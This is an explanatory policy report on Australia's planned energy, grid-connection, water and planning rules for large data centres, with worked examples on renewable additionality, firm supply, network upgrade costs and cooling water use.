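A new power plant is "additional" if it exists because of the data centre's money. This is difficult to prove, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the data centre company hadn't signed a contract. The best evidence is the state of the project when the company signed.

A data centre adds no new supply by signing a contract with a solar farm that has been running since 2019, because the farm was already supplying the grid. If it signs with a wind farm whose lenders committed their money a month earlier, the wind farm would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway. A contract probably does add supply if the wind farm had planning approval and a grid connection, but banks refused to fund it until it had a buyer. Even then, the wind farm may have taken the connection or construction crew that another would have used.

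Sam Markham of the battery company Fluence told PV Tech in August that a data centre could pass a renewables test using certificates from existing solar farms without adding any capacity to the grid.

Environmental campaigners think much of the industry's current buying is from plants that would have been built anyway. A Greenpeace report led by the climate analyst Ketan Joshi examined the plants behind data centres' power purchase agreements. It found that many were close to completion and unlikely to have needed a data centre's support, the Riverine Herald reported. The industry replied that it wanted more viable projects to be available for long-term contracts, and that some were stuck in approval processes. Both could be right, because if few projects are available, companies will sign with the ones nearest completion.

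Under the AEMC's test, a project counts as new if it has not reached financial close, the point at which lenders and investors commit their money. The data centre would not have to prove that the project depended on it. The test is easy to apply and would exclude the first two plants above. But it would include a wind farm that was due to reach financial close next week even without the data centre. It would also include projects that had already won support from the federal Capacity Investment Scheme, which protects new plants against low revenue. The AEMC reasons that some of these projects still need extra money to go ahead.

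Proving that each plant would not have been built anyway matters less if total demand for certificates is high enough. Suppose developers would have built wind and solar farms generating 10 TWh a year without the duty, and data centres have to buy certificates for 8 TWh. They could buy them all cheaply from those plants, and nothing extra would get built. If they had to buy certificates for 14 TWh, the price would have to rise until somebody built plants to generate another 4 TWh. The duty therefore works best when it is large compared with the supply that would have been built anyway. The 70% option and the exemption for existing centres would both make it smaller, which is a reason to worry about them.

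Timing is another problem because a wind or solar farm takes longer to build than a data centre. The AEMC suggested accepting certificates from existing plants at first, then phasing those certificates out. In the meantime, the data centre would add demand without adding supply. *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* (Williamson, 2026) reported an estimate that this could add A$40 billion to power bills, and an argument that data centres should bear the cost if the government allows the delay.

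### From "renewable" to "flexible"

At first, ministers were clear that the new supply should be renewable. In February 2026 the energy minister, Chris Bowen, said that data centres had to build new energy and that it "will be renewable" (quoted in Australian Energy Council, 2026). On 8 May state and federal energy ministers agreed that data centres should offset their demand with renewable generation and firming. Only Queensland did not agree, according to National Account.

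Energy ministers met again on 28 July, after Albanese had repeated the commitment to renewables in his July speech. This time the Northern Territory joined Queensland in opposition, while the other governments supported federal legislation to make large data centres underwrite new renewable supply. Those governments also agreed to work on rules requiring the new plants to be in the same state or territory as the data centre, unless that state or territory's government opted out. w.media gave a jurisdiction too small to host its own renewable generation as an example of one that might opt out. Queensland dissented from the whole communique.

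The AEMC had advised against always requiring plants to be in the same state as the data centre, because a Sydney data centre might find cheaper wind power in Victoria. But Victorian wind is little help to Sydney when the transmission lines between the two states are full, so the AEMC suggested taking that risk into account when assessing a data centre's firm supply.

The Northern Territory had a project to protect, a 2-gigawatt precinct of AI data centres that the gas company Beetaloo Energy planned to run on gas from the territory's Beetaloo Basin. w.media asked the territory and the federal energy department whether such a project could comply with the national framework, but neither had answered by the time it published.

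In early August Bowen told the National Press Club that the Commonwealth would use "all its powers" to prevent a "race to the bottom". MacroBusiness' *Someone tell Bowen* (2026), a hostile commentary, argued that he was probably exceeding the Commonwealth's constitutional powers. On 25 August, Stanciuc's *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* (2026) reported that the government still planned to legislate despite Queensland's refusal.

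National Cabinet met the next day. Albanese said afterwards that the leaders had reached a common position and accommodated the states' differences "in a flexible way". Crisafulli, the Queensland premier, said the state could now "enable that energy mix" to attract data centres. InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026) reported that the two governments had forced Albanese to back down. South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, gave a milder account, saying that renewables would be the main source of power for data centres but that Queensland was different because the state owns power stations.

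Two days later Bowen insisted there were "no exceptions and no carve-outs". MinterEllison quoted him as saying the only change was that state-owned electricity companies could apply to the Commonwealth if they thought they could supply data centres more cheaply than renewables could. The Commonwealth would make the final decision, according to SolarQuotes' *Data Centres Told BYO Power And Don’t Send Households The Bill*.

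That looks very much like a carve-out, though a narrower one than Queensland and the territory claimed. Suppose Queensland's government-owned power company applies to supply a 100 MW data centre from an existing coal station. The company paid to build the station decades ago, so it can easily undercut a new wind farm. If Bowen's test compares only prices, the application succeeds, and the centre uses existing coal power without underwriting any new supply. If the company must compare the cost of a new coal or gas plant with the cost of new renewables, the test will be much harder to pass.

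The Beetaloo precinct might not benefit, because it is a proposed private project and Bowen mentioned only government-owned companies. The territory owns its electricity system, so its utility could perhaps apply on the precinct's behalf. Or, if the federal duty applied only to centres connected to a grid, the developer could avoid it by building its own power plant and staying off the grid.

*Massive loophole* (Hannam, 2026) reported that the September consultation paper had raised doubts about the government's determination to power new data centres with renewables and limit their emissions. The day before, *Bowen test* (Hannam, 2026) had described a proposed centre costing more than A$30 billion that, according to analysts, could take up to a fifth of a state's grid supply unless it had to bring its own renewables. At that size, a single successful application could matter more than the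 percentage that applied to everyone else.

Hannam (2026), in *Giant loophole*, reported in mid-November that the renewable developers that would build the plants still disagreed over how certificates should count. As of early December, Bowen's August statement is still the clearest account of when a data centre could use something other than renewables. Albanese indicated in August that the government would introduce draft legislation by the end of 2026, but it has not published any.

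### Rules on firm supply

Renewable certificates don't ensure that power will be available in the evening. PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* pointed out that a data centre's demand can strain the grid at that time.

The AEMC therefore proposed a second duty. The owner of a new data centre would have to show the Australian Energy Regulator, which enforces the market rules, that it had enough firm contracts to cover the centre's expected load. The regulator would check every one to three years. An owner who failed to fix a shortfall would face a civil penalty, and the centre could be among the first to lose power in an emergency.

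Many firm contracts are purely financial. Under a cap contract, for instance, the seller pays the buyer whenever the wholesale price goes above A$300 per megawatt-hour. The seller usually owns a gas plant or a battery and has a strong incentive to keep it ready, because the seller loses money if it isn't running at those times. A data centre could also pay to use somebody else's battery or build its own. A contract for whatever a solar farm generates would count for little, and the regulator could disregard emergency generators that play no part in the market.

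Some of the contracts would have to be with new plants or storage. A company couldn't rely entirely on caps bought on an exchange, because nobody can trace those to a particular new plant.

The AEMC did not say how many hours the firm supply must last, though the duration largely determines which technology is chosen. If the 100 MW centre needs firm supply only for a two-hour evening peak, a 200 MWh battery is enough. If it needs supply for a 14-hour night or several calm days, gas turbines and pumped hydro (which stores energy by pumping water uphill) become much more attractive. MinterEllison also asked whether the contracts must cover a centre's maximum demand at all times, or only when the market operator forecasts a shortage.

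Ministers agreed in July to have formal requests for the rule changes ready by September. Hannam (2026) reported on Bowen's proposal at the end of October in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*. The AEMC's indicative timetable allows 12 to 18 months to make the rules and another 12 to 18 months to put them into effect. If the process started in late October 2026, owners would have to start complying between late 2028 and late 2029. The certificates could begin about a year after the federal law passes. If Parliament passed it in mid-2027, new data centres could spend months buying renewable certificates before they had any duty to secure power for the night.

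Gas is allowed for firming, which the AEMC understands to include open-cycle gas turbines (quick to start but expensive to run), batteries and pumped hydro. Ministers could exclude particular technologies, but *Energy minister for Australia's most renewable state* (Hannam, 2026) reports that in November the state's minister was "absolutely fine" with data centres firmed by gas. Hannam presents this as a possible departure from the federal plan, but it fits the AEMC's advice as long as the data centre also has its renewable certificates.

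The two duties together could still permit a lot of gas generation. A gas turbine that backed up a large wind farm for 200 hours a year would satisfy both. A turbine that ran every night beside a solar farm might too, if the law counted certificates only over a whole year. Separate peak and off-peak certificates would make it harder to rely on gas every night.

### The case for gas and coal

Supporters of gas and coal point out that data centres run day and night. Many centres aim for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. MacroBusiness argued that data centres need the stable power gas can provide. This is a good argument for keeping gas plants available, which the AEMC accepts in its proposals, but a weaker one for running them continuously. Gregor Verbic, an energy researcher at the University of Sydney, told InDaily Queensland that gas is expensive,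 and that renewables with large-scale storage and possibly some gas would be cheaper.

Opposition Leader Angus Taylor argued that a plan favouring one technology would "raise the cost of energy for all Australians", as Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reported. The price modelling for New South Wales and Victoria only partly addresses his objection, because it compares a grid that gets new renewables and storage with one that doesn't. This supports requiring data centres to bring new supply, but it doesn't show that the supply has to be renewable. A rule that let companies build new plants of any kind might also hold prices down.

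However, Gordon and Runciman (2026) warned in *The data centre black hole that could swallow Labor’s gas reservation policy* that data centres' growing demand for energy could derail the government's plan to reserve gas for Australian users. If they are right, factories and households that burn gas could pay for data centres' decision to use it.

Queensland can offer cheap power from existing coal stations, but several of the grid's coal stations are about to close, and Verbic said new capacity was not being built fast enough to replace them. A data centre that takes power from a coal station today will need another source when the station closes, as will the station's other customers.

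Crisafulli's main argument, which he made in the state parliament, was that "we should choose the energy mix, not a minister in Canberra." The Northern Territory's chief minister, Lia Finocchiaro, also objected to Canberra overriding its decisions on energy and investment. Her claim is stronger than his on prices and reliability, because the territory isn't connected to the main grid, so a shortage there would not affect Sydney, whereas Queensland shares its grid with New South Wales and Victoria. Jeremy Cooper, who chairs a carbon advisory board, replied to both governments that states should compete on planning, infrastructure and skills but should not be free to undercut a national minimum.

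Fewer companies may take up the offer of gas and coal than either side expects. The Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, argued that a fossil-fuelled boom in the north was unlikely if it had not already happened, because most people live elsewhere and the electricity would be expensive. Queensland's 1% share of current demand supports this. The institute was more concerned that slow construction of wind and solar farms would hold back data centres in New South Wales and Victoria.

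The company Cloud Carrier has proposed a gas-fired plant, with a capacity of 700 MW according to the Benalla Ensign, for a data centre in the Southern Highlands of New South Wales. Greenpeace calculated in its report that the plant would wipe out all the emissions cuts the state expects to make in 2028. An opinion article in The Point (2026) argued that companies could offset such emissions on paper by buying credits that scientists have discredited.

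A report commissioned by Data Centres Australia estimated that 1.9 gigawatts of data centres serving overseas customers would cause 3.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions if Australia hosted them and 11.9 million tonnes if Indonesia did. This is a fair reason not to drive data centres away, if they would otherwise go to Indonesia. It only weakly supports using gas to power them, because the benefit comes from Australia's cleaner electricity and would shrink if new centres ran on fossil fuels.

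Much of the dispute arises because the duty has two purposes. Requiring new, reliable supply protects other customers from shortages and higher prices, and a new gas plant could do that. Requiring the supply to be renewable limits emissions. The Grattan Institute noted that Australia places no restrictions on emissions from electricity. Any gas or coal power the government approves for a data centre is therefore likely to add to the country's emissions. If there were a general limit, the government could let data centres choose their own power and make them compete with everyone else for the right to pollute.

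## Paying for grid connections and cutting power use when the grid is short

A new wind farm is little use to a data centre if the power lines between them are at capacity. Large electricity users connect either to the transmission network, which carries high-voltage power over long distances, or to a distribution network, which delivers it to homes and businesses. Most Australian data centres connect to distribution networks, according to MinterEllison.

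A large electricity user already pays for the line and equipment that link its site to the edge of the shared network. The dispute is over upgrades to the shared network itself, which may be needed if, for example, a new data centre overloads a transmission line that also serves half a city. Bowen's *Improving cost recovery arrangements in the National Electricity Market* (2026), the federal energy minister's application to change the National Electricity Rules, explains that large users typically contribute no capital to these upgrades. The network company usually recovers the cost from all its customers through network charges over many years. MinterEllison estimated that network charges make up 40% to 50% of an industrial customer's energy bill.

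### An illustrative upgrade

Suppose a network costs A$1 billion a year and its customers use 20 million MWh, so it charges them A$50 per MWh. A household that uses 5 MWh a year pays A$250. Then a data centre that draws 100 MW connects to the network. It adds 876,000 MWh a year to the total and causes an upgrade that costs A$65 million a year.

| Who pays for the upgrade | Data centre's yearly network charges | Household's yearly network charges |
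|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to use | A$45 million | A$255 |
| The data centre, on top of its ordinary charges | A$107 million | A$240 |
| Everyone, but the data centre has closed | Nothing | A$266 |

When the data centre pays for the upgrade, the household's charges fall below A$250 because the centre also pays a share of the existing network's costs. Even if all customers shared the cost of the upgrade, the household's charges would still fall as long as the upgrade cost less than about A$44 million a year. A big new customer can therefore lower other people's network charges. Bowen accepts this, but argues that data centres should still contribute to the upgrades they trigger.

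The household is worst off if the network company builds the upgrade and the data centre then closes. The risk is serious because developers often ask for far more capacity than they use.

### Bowen's two rule change requests

Bowen split his proposals into two requests so that the AEMC could deal with the simpler changes first if necessary, but he preferred that it consider both requests together.

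| Request | Rules affected | Position now | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 5.3AA | Data centres on distribution networks have no duty to negotiate payment for transmission upgrades | They pay for the transmission upgrades they cause |
| 1 | Rules 6.21 and 6A.28 | Network companies may ask for financial security | They must get it from large connections, for example through a bank guarantee or prepayment |
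| 1 | Clause 6A.19.2(8) and Schedule 6.2.1(e)(8) | With the regulator's approval, companies can sometimes shift the unpaid cost of a customer's equipment to everyone | Tighter limits on shifting these costs |
| 1 | Clause 5.18A.2 | A public register covers large generators but not large users | A register covers existing and proposed users of 5 MW or more |
| 2 | Rule 5.18 | Users can fund shared transmission upgrades, but rarely do | Clearer rules, and compensation when later users share the upgrade |
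| 2 | New rule in Chapter 6A | Users on the transmission network do not pay for state energy schemes | States can make them contribute |
| 2 | Schedule 5.11 or a new guideline | Transmission users negotiate their contributions case by case | More explicit pricing, perhaps per megawatt or kilometre |

It will be hard to decide which data centre caused an upgrade. Because of data centre growth, Sydney needs the Sydney Ring South transmission project three years earlier than planned, at an extra cost of A$1 billion in present-value terms. A developer could fairly argue that it should pay only for having the line early, because Sydney was going to need the line anyway. The developer would also have to split that cost with every other data centre in the area. Mallesons' *Who pays for the grid?* predicted that determining each centre's share would take more work.

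The AEMC received the request documents on 22 July and in early August listed them as pending, meaning it had not started the formal process. Mallesons expected that process to take 6 to 12 months. The firm also noted that Bowen had not said whether the charges would apply to data centres already seeking a connection, and that charges could rise after investors had committed money.

The complaint is reasonable, but exempting everyone in the queue would be expensive. Clayton Utz's *Transgrid's new Network Capacity Allocation Policy* (2026) reported that data centres were seeking up to 28 gigawatts in New South Wales in July, with about 13 gigawatts in advanced discussions. The state's average demand is between 7.5 and 10 gigawatts. Exempting only developers that have signed a connection agreement would protect those with the most to lose, and the rules would still apply to most of the queue.

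Network companies and states have begun to act without waiting for the AEMC. Transgrid, which runs the New South Wales transmission network, announced in *New transmission capacity in Sydney to be funded by data centres* (2026) that data centres could connect to its network in the Sydney basin only after users had paid for upgrades. The state government also wants to charge developers directly. Under the proposals described in Mallesons' *Another big day for data centres…in NSW* (2026), a developer asking for 100 MW in Sydney would pay a A$3 million bond when applying and a A$20 million network upgrade fee before signing its connection agreement. It would also have to guarantee payment for the capacity, even if it did not use it.

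The bond is meant to deter speculative applications, and there is some evidence that this works. Bowen's request cites Ohio, where stronger financial requirements halved the queue. The data centre operator CDC welcomed a demanding standard in New South Wales because it should separate genuine projects from speculative ones.

### Data centres that disconnect suddenly

The AEMC's July advice to energy ministers had four parts. Besides the duties to obtain renewable certificates and firm supply, it recommended that large data centres register with the market operator, AEMO, and that connection agreements reward centres for being flexible. Registered centres would send AEMO live data on their power use, and AEMO could direct them to help in an emergency. AEMO has separately asked for better live data on large users in its *Electricity Rule Change Request* (2026).

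The AEMC is dealing with sudden disconnections through a separate rule change. When a fault makes the voltage dip, a data centre can switch to its own batteries and generators within moments to protect its computers. If many centres do this together, power stations produce far more than customers are using, which can destabilise the grid and cause more equipment to disconnect. The AEMC reported that in July 2024, 60 data centres in the US state of Virginia stopped drawing 1,500 MW from the grid at once after a single fault.

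The AEMC's draft rule of March 2026 would require large data centres to "ride through" certain disturbances. They would have to stay connected and return to normal consumption within a set time, according to W.Media's *Australia moves to tighten grid rules for data centres*. The AEMC extended its deadline after the draft drew complex objections, and planned to publish the final rule on 29 October.

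Amazon's cloud business opposed the ride-through requirements. Renew Economy reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and other operators had already forced the Texas grid operator to drop a similar rule. Their concern is understandable, because they promise customers almost uninterrupted service, which a voltage dip can threaten. But a data centre that protects itself by disconnecting can cause blackouts for people who never agreed to that risk. MinterEllison suggested that a battery beside the centre could help it stay connected and maintain its service.

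### Cutting demand by 25% for two hours

Demand flexibility is a large user's ability to draw less power from the grid when supply is short. New South Wales has proposed requiring data centres to be able to cut their grid demand by 25% of their forecast average load for up to two hours. A centre with a forecast average load of 100 MW would have to be able to cut 25 MW, or 50 MWh over the full two hours. The network company or AEMO would call for the cut, for instance when reserves were low or wholesale prices passed a set level.

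**Backup generators** are the cheapest option because most centres already own them. At 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, they would use about 13,500 litres in the two hours, which would cost A$27,000 at A$2 a litre and emit about 36 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A gas plant supplying the grid would also emit carbon dioxide, so the stronger objection is that diesel generators release fine particles and nitrogen oxides close to homes. Sydney data centres' generators have a combined capacity comparable to that of larger gas power plants, according to Gadens' *Data centre planning approvals in New South Wales*. The state's proposal does not allow diesel to count towards the 25%.

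**A battery** produces no exhaust, although the power stations that charge it may. At an assumed A$500 per kilowatt-hour of storage, a 50 MWh battery would cost A$25 million, which is a lot to spend if it is used only in a few emergencies a year. But the state's guidelines already call for data centres to contract for storage alongside their renewable power, with at least 25% of the generating capacity for four hours. With 300 MW of mostly wind power, the 100 MW centre would need 75 MW of storage, holding 300 MWh. If the centre put a third of that storage at or near its site, it could make the two-hour cut twice on one charge, and the same storage would count towards both requirements.

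**Delayed computing** needs no extra equipment but leaves expensive chips idle. Suppose each megawatt powers A$40 million worth of chips that last five years. Pausing 25 MW of these chips for two hours would waste about A$46,000 of their working life. A company training an AI model could accept that loss and catch up overnight, but a hospital couldn't wait two hours for a patient's records.

The AEMC advised against requiring the same flexibility from all data centres. It judged that very large cloud companies could shift some of their work, but that co-location operators could shift little of theirs because their customers control the computers. It preferred voluntary agreements, with faster grid connections for centres that offered to cut their power use.

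This is a good argument against making every centre pause its computing. It is weaker against the New South Wales proposal, because a co-location operator could use a battery and leave its customers' computers running. The state also would not charge the upgrade fee on capacity that a centre agrees not to use at certain times. If the 25 MW counted, the centre in Sydney would save A$5 million.

Texas requires new data centres of 75 MW or more to accept power cuts or use backup generation when the grid is under stress, according to the AEMC. Hannam reported that Bowen's October proposal on firm supply could also force some Australian data centres to power down.

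### Will household bills rise?

At their July meeting, most energy ministers supported national standards to ensure that "consumers face no price impacts from data centres entering the grids", as quoted by MinterEllison. This goes much further than making data centres pay for their own connections.

Bowen's requests deal well with network charges. If the AEMC adopts them, data centres would pay for more of the upgrades they cause, and bank guarantees would protect households when a centre closes early or never reaches full capacity. Households could still bear some costs. Transmission projects often cost more than forecast, and Bowen only asked the AEMC to consider ways to recover the difference from data centres. He also warned that network companies compete for large customers and may undercharge them for connections. The companies' industry group, Energy Networks Australia, supports making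 data centres pay the network costs they cause, but the regulator would still need to check each company's prices.

Wholesale electricity prices are harder to control. In the main grid, the most expensive power station needed at a given time generally sets the wholesale price for all of them. Suppose cheaper stations can supply 8,000 MW at A$80 per MWh. If the 100 MW data centre raises demand from 7,920 MW to 8,020 MW, a gas plant that charges A$200 per MWh also has to run. The other customers' power then costs about A$950,000 more for that hour, even though the data centre has paid for its own connection and electricity. Households wouldn't notice immediately, because retailers buy much of their power in advance, but frequent high prices would make later contracts more expensive.

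If the data centre cut its use by 25 MW, the market would no longer need the gas plant and the price would return to A$80. A two-hour cut can therefore save other customers far more than it costs the data centre. It can't make up for a shortage that lasts all week, or for a grid that needs expensive plants every evening. According to a US report covered by Techstrong.it in 2025, the idea that flexible data centres need no new capacity is "a regulatory fiction". Data centres would still have to bring new supply on time.

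PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and 12 other states, shows what can happen when it doesn't. The environmental group NRDC estimated in *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM* that data centre growth would cost PJM's customers another US$163 billion through 2033, or about US$70 a month for an average family by 2028. Most of the money would go to the owners of existing power stations, because few new ones could open in time. The figures don't apply to Australia, where the main grid has no separate market for generating capacity like PJM's. But new power stations could be delayed in Australia too, because the AEMC's advice would let data centres start by using certificates from existing wind and solar farms.

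Ministers can therefore credibly promise that households won't pay for most of the network upgrades data centres need, but not that data centres won't affect prices. It would also be hard to tell whether ministers had kept the broader promise, because coal closures, gas prices and the weather also affect bills. A promise about network upgrades would be easier to check if the regulator published the cost of each upgrade and how much data centres had paid towards it.

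## Water, location and local communities

Many of a data centre's effects depend on its location and cooling method. It can draw power from a wind farm hundreds of kilometres away, but its cooling water usually comes from the local supply, and its neighbours hear its fans.

### How data centres use water

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In evaporative cooling, pumps send warm water to a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Evaporating one litre removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. Salts stay behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the remaining water and tops up the system.

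Air cooling, or dry cooling, works like a car radiator. Fans blow heat away from coils, so the centre uses very little water. But the fans need more electricity, and generating it can use water too, as Pursuit's *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply* pointed out.

A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the computers in sealed pipes. The heat still has to leave the building, through either fans or a cooling tower. A developer who promises closed-loop cooling therefore hasn't told the council how much water the centre will use.

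### A centre that uses 2.4 million litres a day

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. A lower score is better. Computers that draw 100 MW all day use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours, so at 1 litre per kilowatt-hour the centre needs 2.4 million litres a day, or 876 million a year. If an average home uses 500 litres a day, the centre's daily water use would supply 4,800 homes.

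It is still only about 0.15% of Sydney's water. Infrastructure Australia's *Secure, Sustainable Water for Growth* put the city's total at 604 billion litres in 2023–24, of which 6.7% was recycled.

Novo reported in *Australia sets the rules* that data centres could together need 15% to 20% of Sydney's water supply by 2035, or roughly 90 billion to 120 billion litres a year. This is hard to reconcile with AEMO's forecast that all the data centres on the main eastern and southern grid will use 34 TWh of electricity in the year to June 2036. At 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, they would need at most 34 billion litres, less than 6% of Sydney's supply even if they were all in Sydney. The water forecast may be based on what developers have requested, or on demand on the hottest days, rather than on likely average use.

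The amount of water data centres request can be a poor guide to how much they will use. Greater Western Water, a Melbourne utility, supplied 13 data centres with a combined 33 million litres over a year, according to the Victorian Government. It is now assessing 19 applications for a combined 19.7 billion litres a year, about 4% of Melbourne's supply. The average application is for about 400 times as much water as the average existing centre used. Some of these projects won't go ahead, but until a utility knows which ones, it can't safely promise the same water to anyone else.

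EconoTimes' *Unsustainable* (2026) argued in September that nobody can yet say how much water Australia's planned centres will use, because the data are missing. City-wide percentages would also hide local shortages. Sydney Water's *Data centres* notes that some centres need large, continuous volumes in a few places. Areas outside the big cities may have much less water to spare. The Water Directorate, which represents 92 council-run utilities in New South Wales, said there were "few places" in the state equipped for the pace of growth, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Australian utilities warn data centre demand risks pushing up household bills* (2026). In the Northern Territory's Barkly region, the proposed Project Ares would take up to four billion litres of groundwater a year, more than four times the 100 MW centre's use.

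### When saving water costs electricity

If the 100 MW centre switched to dry cooling, it would save nearly all its water but use 10 MW more power. The owner would save about A$2.6 million a year on water, at A$3 per thousand litres, but spend about A$8.8 million a year on the extra 87,600 MWh, at A$100 per MWh. The owner may also have to secure new renewable supply to match the extra power use.

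HVAC&R News' *Call for mandated data centre energy and water efficiency* quoted a report that found a "commercial imperative" for operators to reduce both energy and water use. Operators do have a commercial reason to cut waste, but at these prices an owner who wants to save money will choose evaporative cooling, which uses more water to save energy.

Evaporative cooling may sometimes be the better choice for the public too. Desalinating seawater takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so replacing all the water the centre evaporates would take about 3,100 MWh, a small fraction of the extra electricity dry cooling uses. This comparison leaves out the cost of building desalination plants and pipes, and desalination would not help an inland town in a drought. A national law requiring the same cooling system everywhere would therefore be a mistake.

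### What "as water efficient as possible" could mean

The July plan would require large data centres to pay for any extra water infrastructure they need and to be "as water efficient as possible", according to Climate Control News' *Framework for large data centres*.

In its heading on water, PM&C's September consultation paper calls for "innovative, efficient and sustainable solutions to minimise water use", repeating the March Expectations almost word for word. This wording does not specify a volume, state a preference for recycled water or leave the decision to water utilities. The Expectations did ask for non-drinking water to be used "where possible", but as guidance.

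Taken literally, "as water efficient as possible" would rule out nearly all evaporative cooling, because dry cooling is almost always possible at some price. A court would be more likely to allow for cost and electricity use, especially if the Act used the phrase "reasonably practicable" from workplace safety law. But each case could then depend on a dispute between engineers, and inspectors need a simpler standard that they can check with a water meter.

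Three simpler tests would give different answers for the hypothetical data centres below, each of which has computers that draw 100 MW. The numerical limit is 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, which Malaysia has recommended, according to e-mc2.gr's *Thirsty work*.

| Data centre | WUE of 1.8 or less | Recycled water where available | Utility confirms there is enough water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney: evaporates drinking water beside a recycled water main; WUE of 1.0 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
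| Melbourne: evaporates recycled water; WUE of 2.0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inland town in drought with no recycled water: dry cooling; WUE of 0.05 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The Melbourne centre fails the numerical test partly because recycled water is often saltier, so the operator has to drain and replace it more often. A limit that counted only drinking water would not penalise the centre for using recycled water. The inland centre would use 120,000 litres a day, but the town might not have even that much. South Australia already requires some applications to include advice from its water utility that there is enough water.

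Water utilities want firm rules on data centres' water use. Adam Lovell, who heads the Water Services Association of Australia, said efficiency standards would "accelerate approvals and build trust", according to techpartner.news' *Calls for efficiency standards for water use in data centres*. The Australian Water Association asked New South Wales to set and regulate targets for water usage effectiveness (WUE), and wanted long-term planning to rely on recycled water. The Climate Council, an environmental group, also suggested a WUE threshold. The Council of Capital City Lord Mayors gave priority to recycled water, closed-loop systems or waterless cooling in its *Data Centres Communique*.

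The industry can point to progress on recycled water. Amazon's planned data centre in western Melbourne will be the first in Victoria to receive recycled water, according to Eco News' *Melton plant leads the way with first recycled water connection* (2026). *Data Centres as Enabling Infrastructure* (2025), a report hosted by the operator AirTrunk, put the industry's spending on water pipelines at A$40 million. The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese's AI data centre plan faces calls for pause* reported that Adam Bandt of the Australian Conservation Foundation wanted developers "compelled" to build water recycling infrastructure. The two positions are similar, although a developer can't do much with recycled water if there is no treatment plant nearby.

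Victoria already makes large new users pay the full cost of the water infrastructure their projects need. A data centre's share of the cost is simple to work out for a pipe that serves only its site, but much harder for a desalination plant that a city also needs for population growth and drought. If the Act covers only pipes, households could still pay for most of the new supply.

### How inspectors could check

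Utilities already meter the water they deliver. To calculate WUE, an inspector would also need readings for the computers' electricity and for any water from bores or tanks. NABERS, a government rating scheme for buildings, already rates data centres' energy efficiency, and w.media's *Water industry urges national water-efficiency standards for ANZ data centres* reported a proposal to add water. An independent rating would be more credible than an owner's figures, but the score would still have to come with total litres and the water's source, because even a very efficient centre can use a lot of water if it is large.

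The regulator's most useful check would be of the cooling design before construction, since replacing a cooling system in a working data centre is expensive. It could approve the design, then use annual readings to see whether the system performs as promised. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the University of Melbourne want national standards to cover future expansions as well, including at centres approved before the standards begin, according to Climate Control News' *Report identifies gaps in regulations* (2026). The standards would then apply to an owner who added cooling towers to an old site.

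### Where large data centres could go

States and councils make most decisions about location, so the federal government plans to work with the states to find the most appropriate places, with input from local communities. Mansour and colleagues expected the standards to steer large centres towards suitable areas.

States and territories currently classify data centres very differently. Western Australia can treat them as warehouses, although data centres need halls of diesel generators and warehouses do not. Victoria treats them as utility installations, which developers can build in many kinds of zone. The Australian Capital Territory has a separate category for them and generally keeps them away from homes. Sonia Qadir, who co-wrote the UNSW and Melbourne report, objected that the warehouse category holds a high-voltage computing site to the same relaxed standards as a storage shed.

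Data centres can compete with housing for land and for water and electricity capacity. The industry group Data Centres Australia told IT Brief Australia that data centres typically go on industrial land, so they don't usually displace homes directly. But a centre that takes the last spare capacity in a water main or substation can delay a housing estate several streets away, and a rule based only on zoning would not account for that.

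Diesel backup generators and cooling fans affect the closest residents most. Operators regularly run the generators to test them. Victoria has statewide noise limits for industrial sites, and its environment regulator licenses backup generators. According to Clayton Utz's *Environment and Sustainable Development 5 Minute Fix 57*, a New South Wales government consultation paper raised the generators' health effects and the clustering of data centres near sensitive sites. Data Centres Australia accepts that worries about noise, traffic and appearance are legitimate, but says planning conditions and consultation can manage them.

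That is a reasonable answer for one centre but less convincing for ten in the same suburb, because each may meet its own limit while the total keeps growing. The UNSW and Melbourne researchers found that regulators have limited ways to assess several large centres that share a water supply or electricity network.

Preferred zones would let a state assess the combined effects first, and could make a shared recycled water pipeline worth building. People living beside a zone would bear more of the noise and traffic, so its boundary would need the same scrutiny as any single project. ECD Online's *Industry calls for action on data centres* reported that WWF-Australia also wants centres kept away from areas of high biodiversity value.

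### Community engagement

PM&C's paper proposes that large centres "engage meaningfully with local communities and councils". In March, the government asked developers to approach water utilities, communities and First Nations peoples early enough to help determine the location.

The timing of public consultation is the easiest part to enforce. A meeting held after a developer has bought the land, reserved the power and ordered the cooling system can change little beyond minor details such as landscaping. The law could require the developer to publish its expected water use, noise and generator testing hours before it applies for planning consent, and then to answer objections in writing. An inspector could check from documents that the developer had met these requirements, but not whether it had seriously considered the objections.

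SmarterArticles' *Ten Thousand Tasmanians Said Wait* (2026) reported that a Tasmanian petition for a moratorium on unfinished AI data centres drew 10,035 signatures, equal to almost 2% of the state's population. The moratorium would last until the state had specific planning laws, a public register of energy and water use, parliamentary oversight of sites above 50 MW, guaranteed permanent local jobs and protection from higher utility bills. Six days before the petition closed, George Town Council approved one of the centres by six votes to one. The developer, Firmus, was seeking more than 400 MW across three sites.

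A federal duty to engage might have got the petitioners the water and energy figures before the vote, though it would not have given them a veto. Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young also wanted a pause on approving and building very large centres until the policy work was done. The argument for waiting is that location and cooling are hard to change later. New South Wales emphasised the opposite risk, warning in Infrastructure NSW's *NSW Data Centre Guidelines* that developers can easily take their investment elsewhere. A state could reduce both risks by approving projects now on condition that they meet the federal standards when these begin.

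Governments can also fail to consult. A Senate inquiry heard an allegation that New South Wales planning officials bypassed key agencies over a data centre and gas-fired power station after the developer threatened legal action, according to The Point's *Developer's legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development*. A duty to consult that applied only to companies would not prevent officials from doing this.

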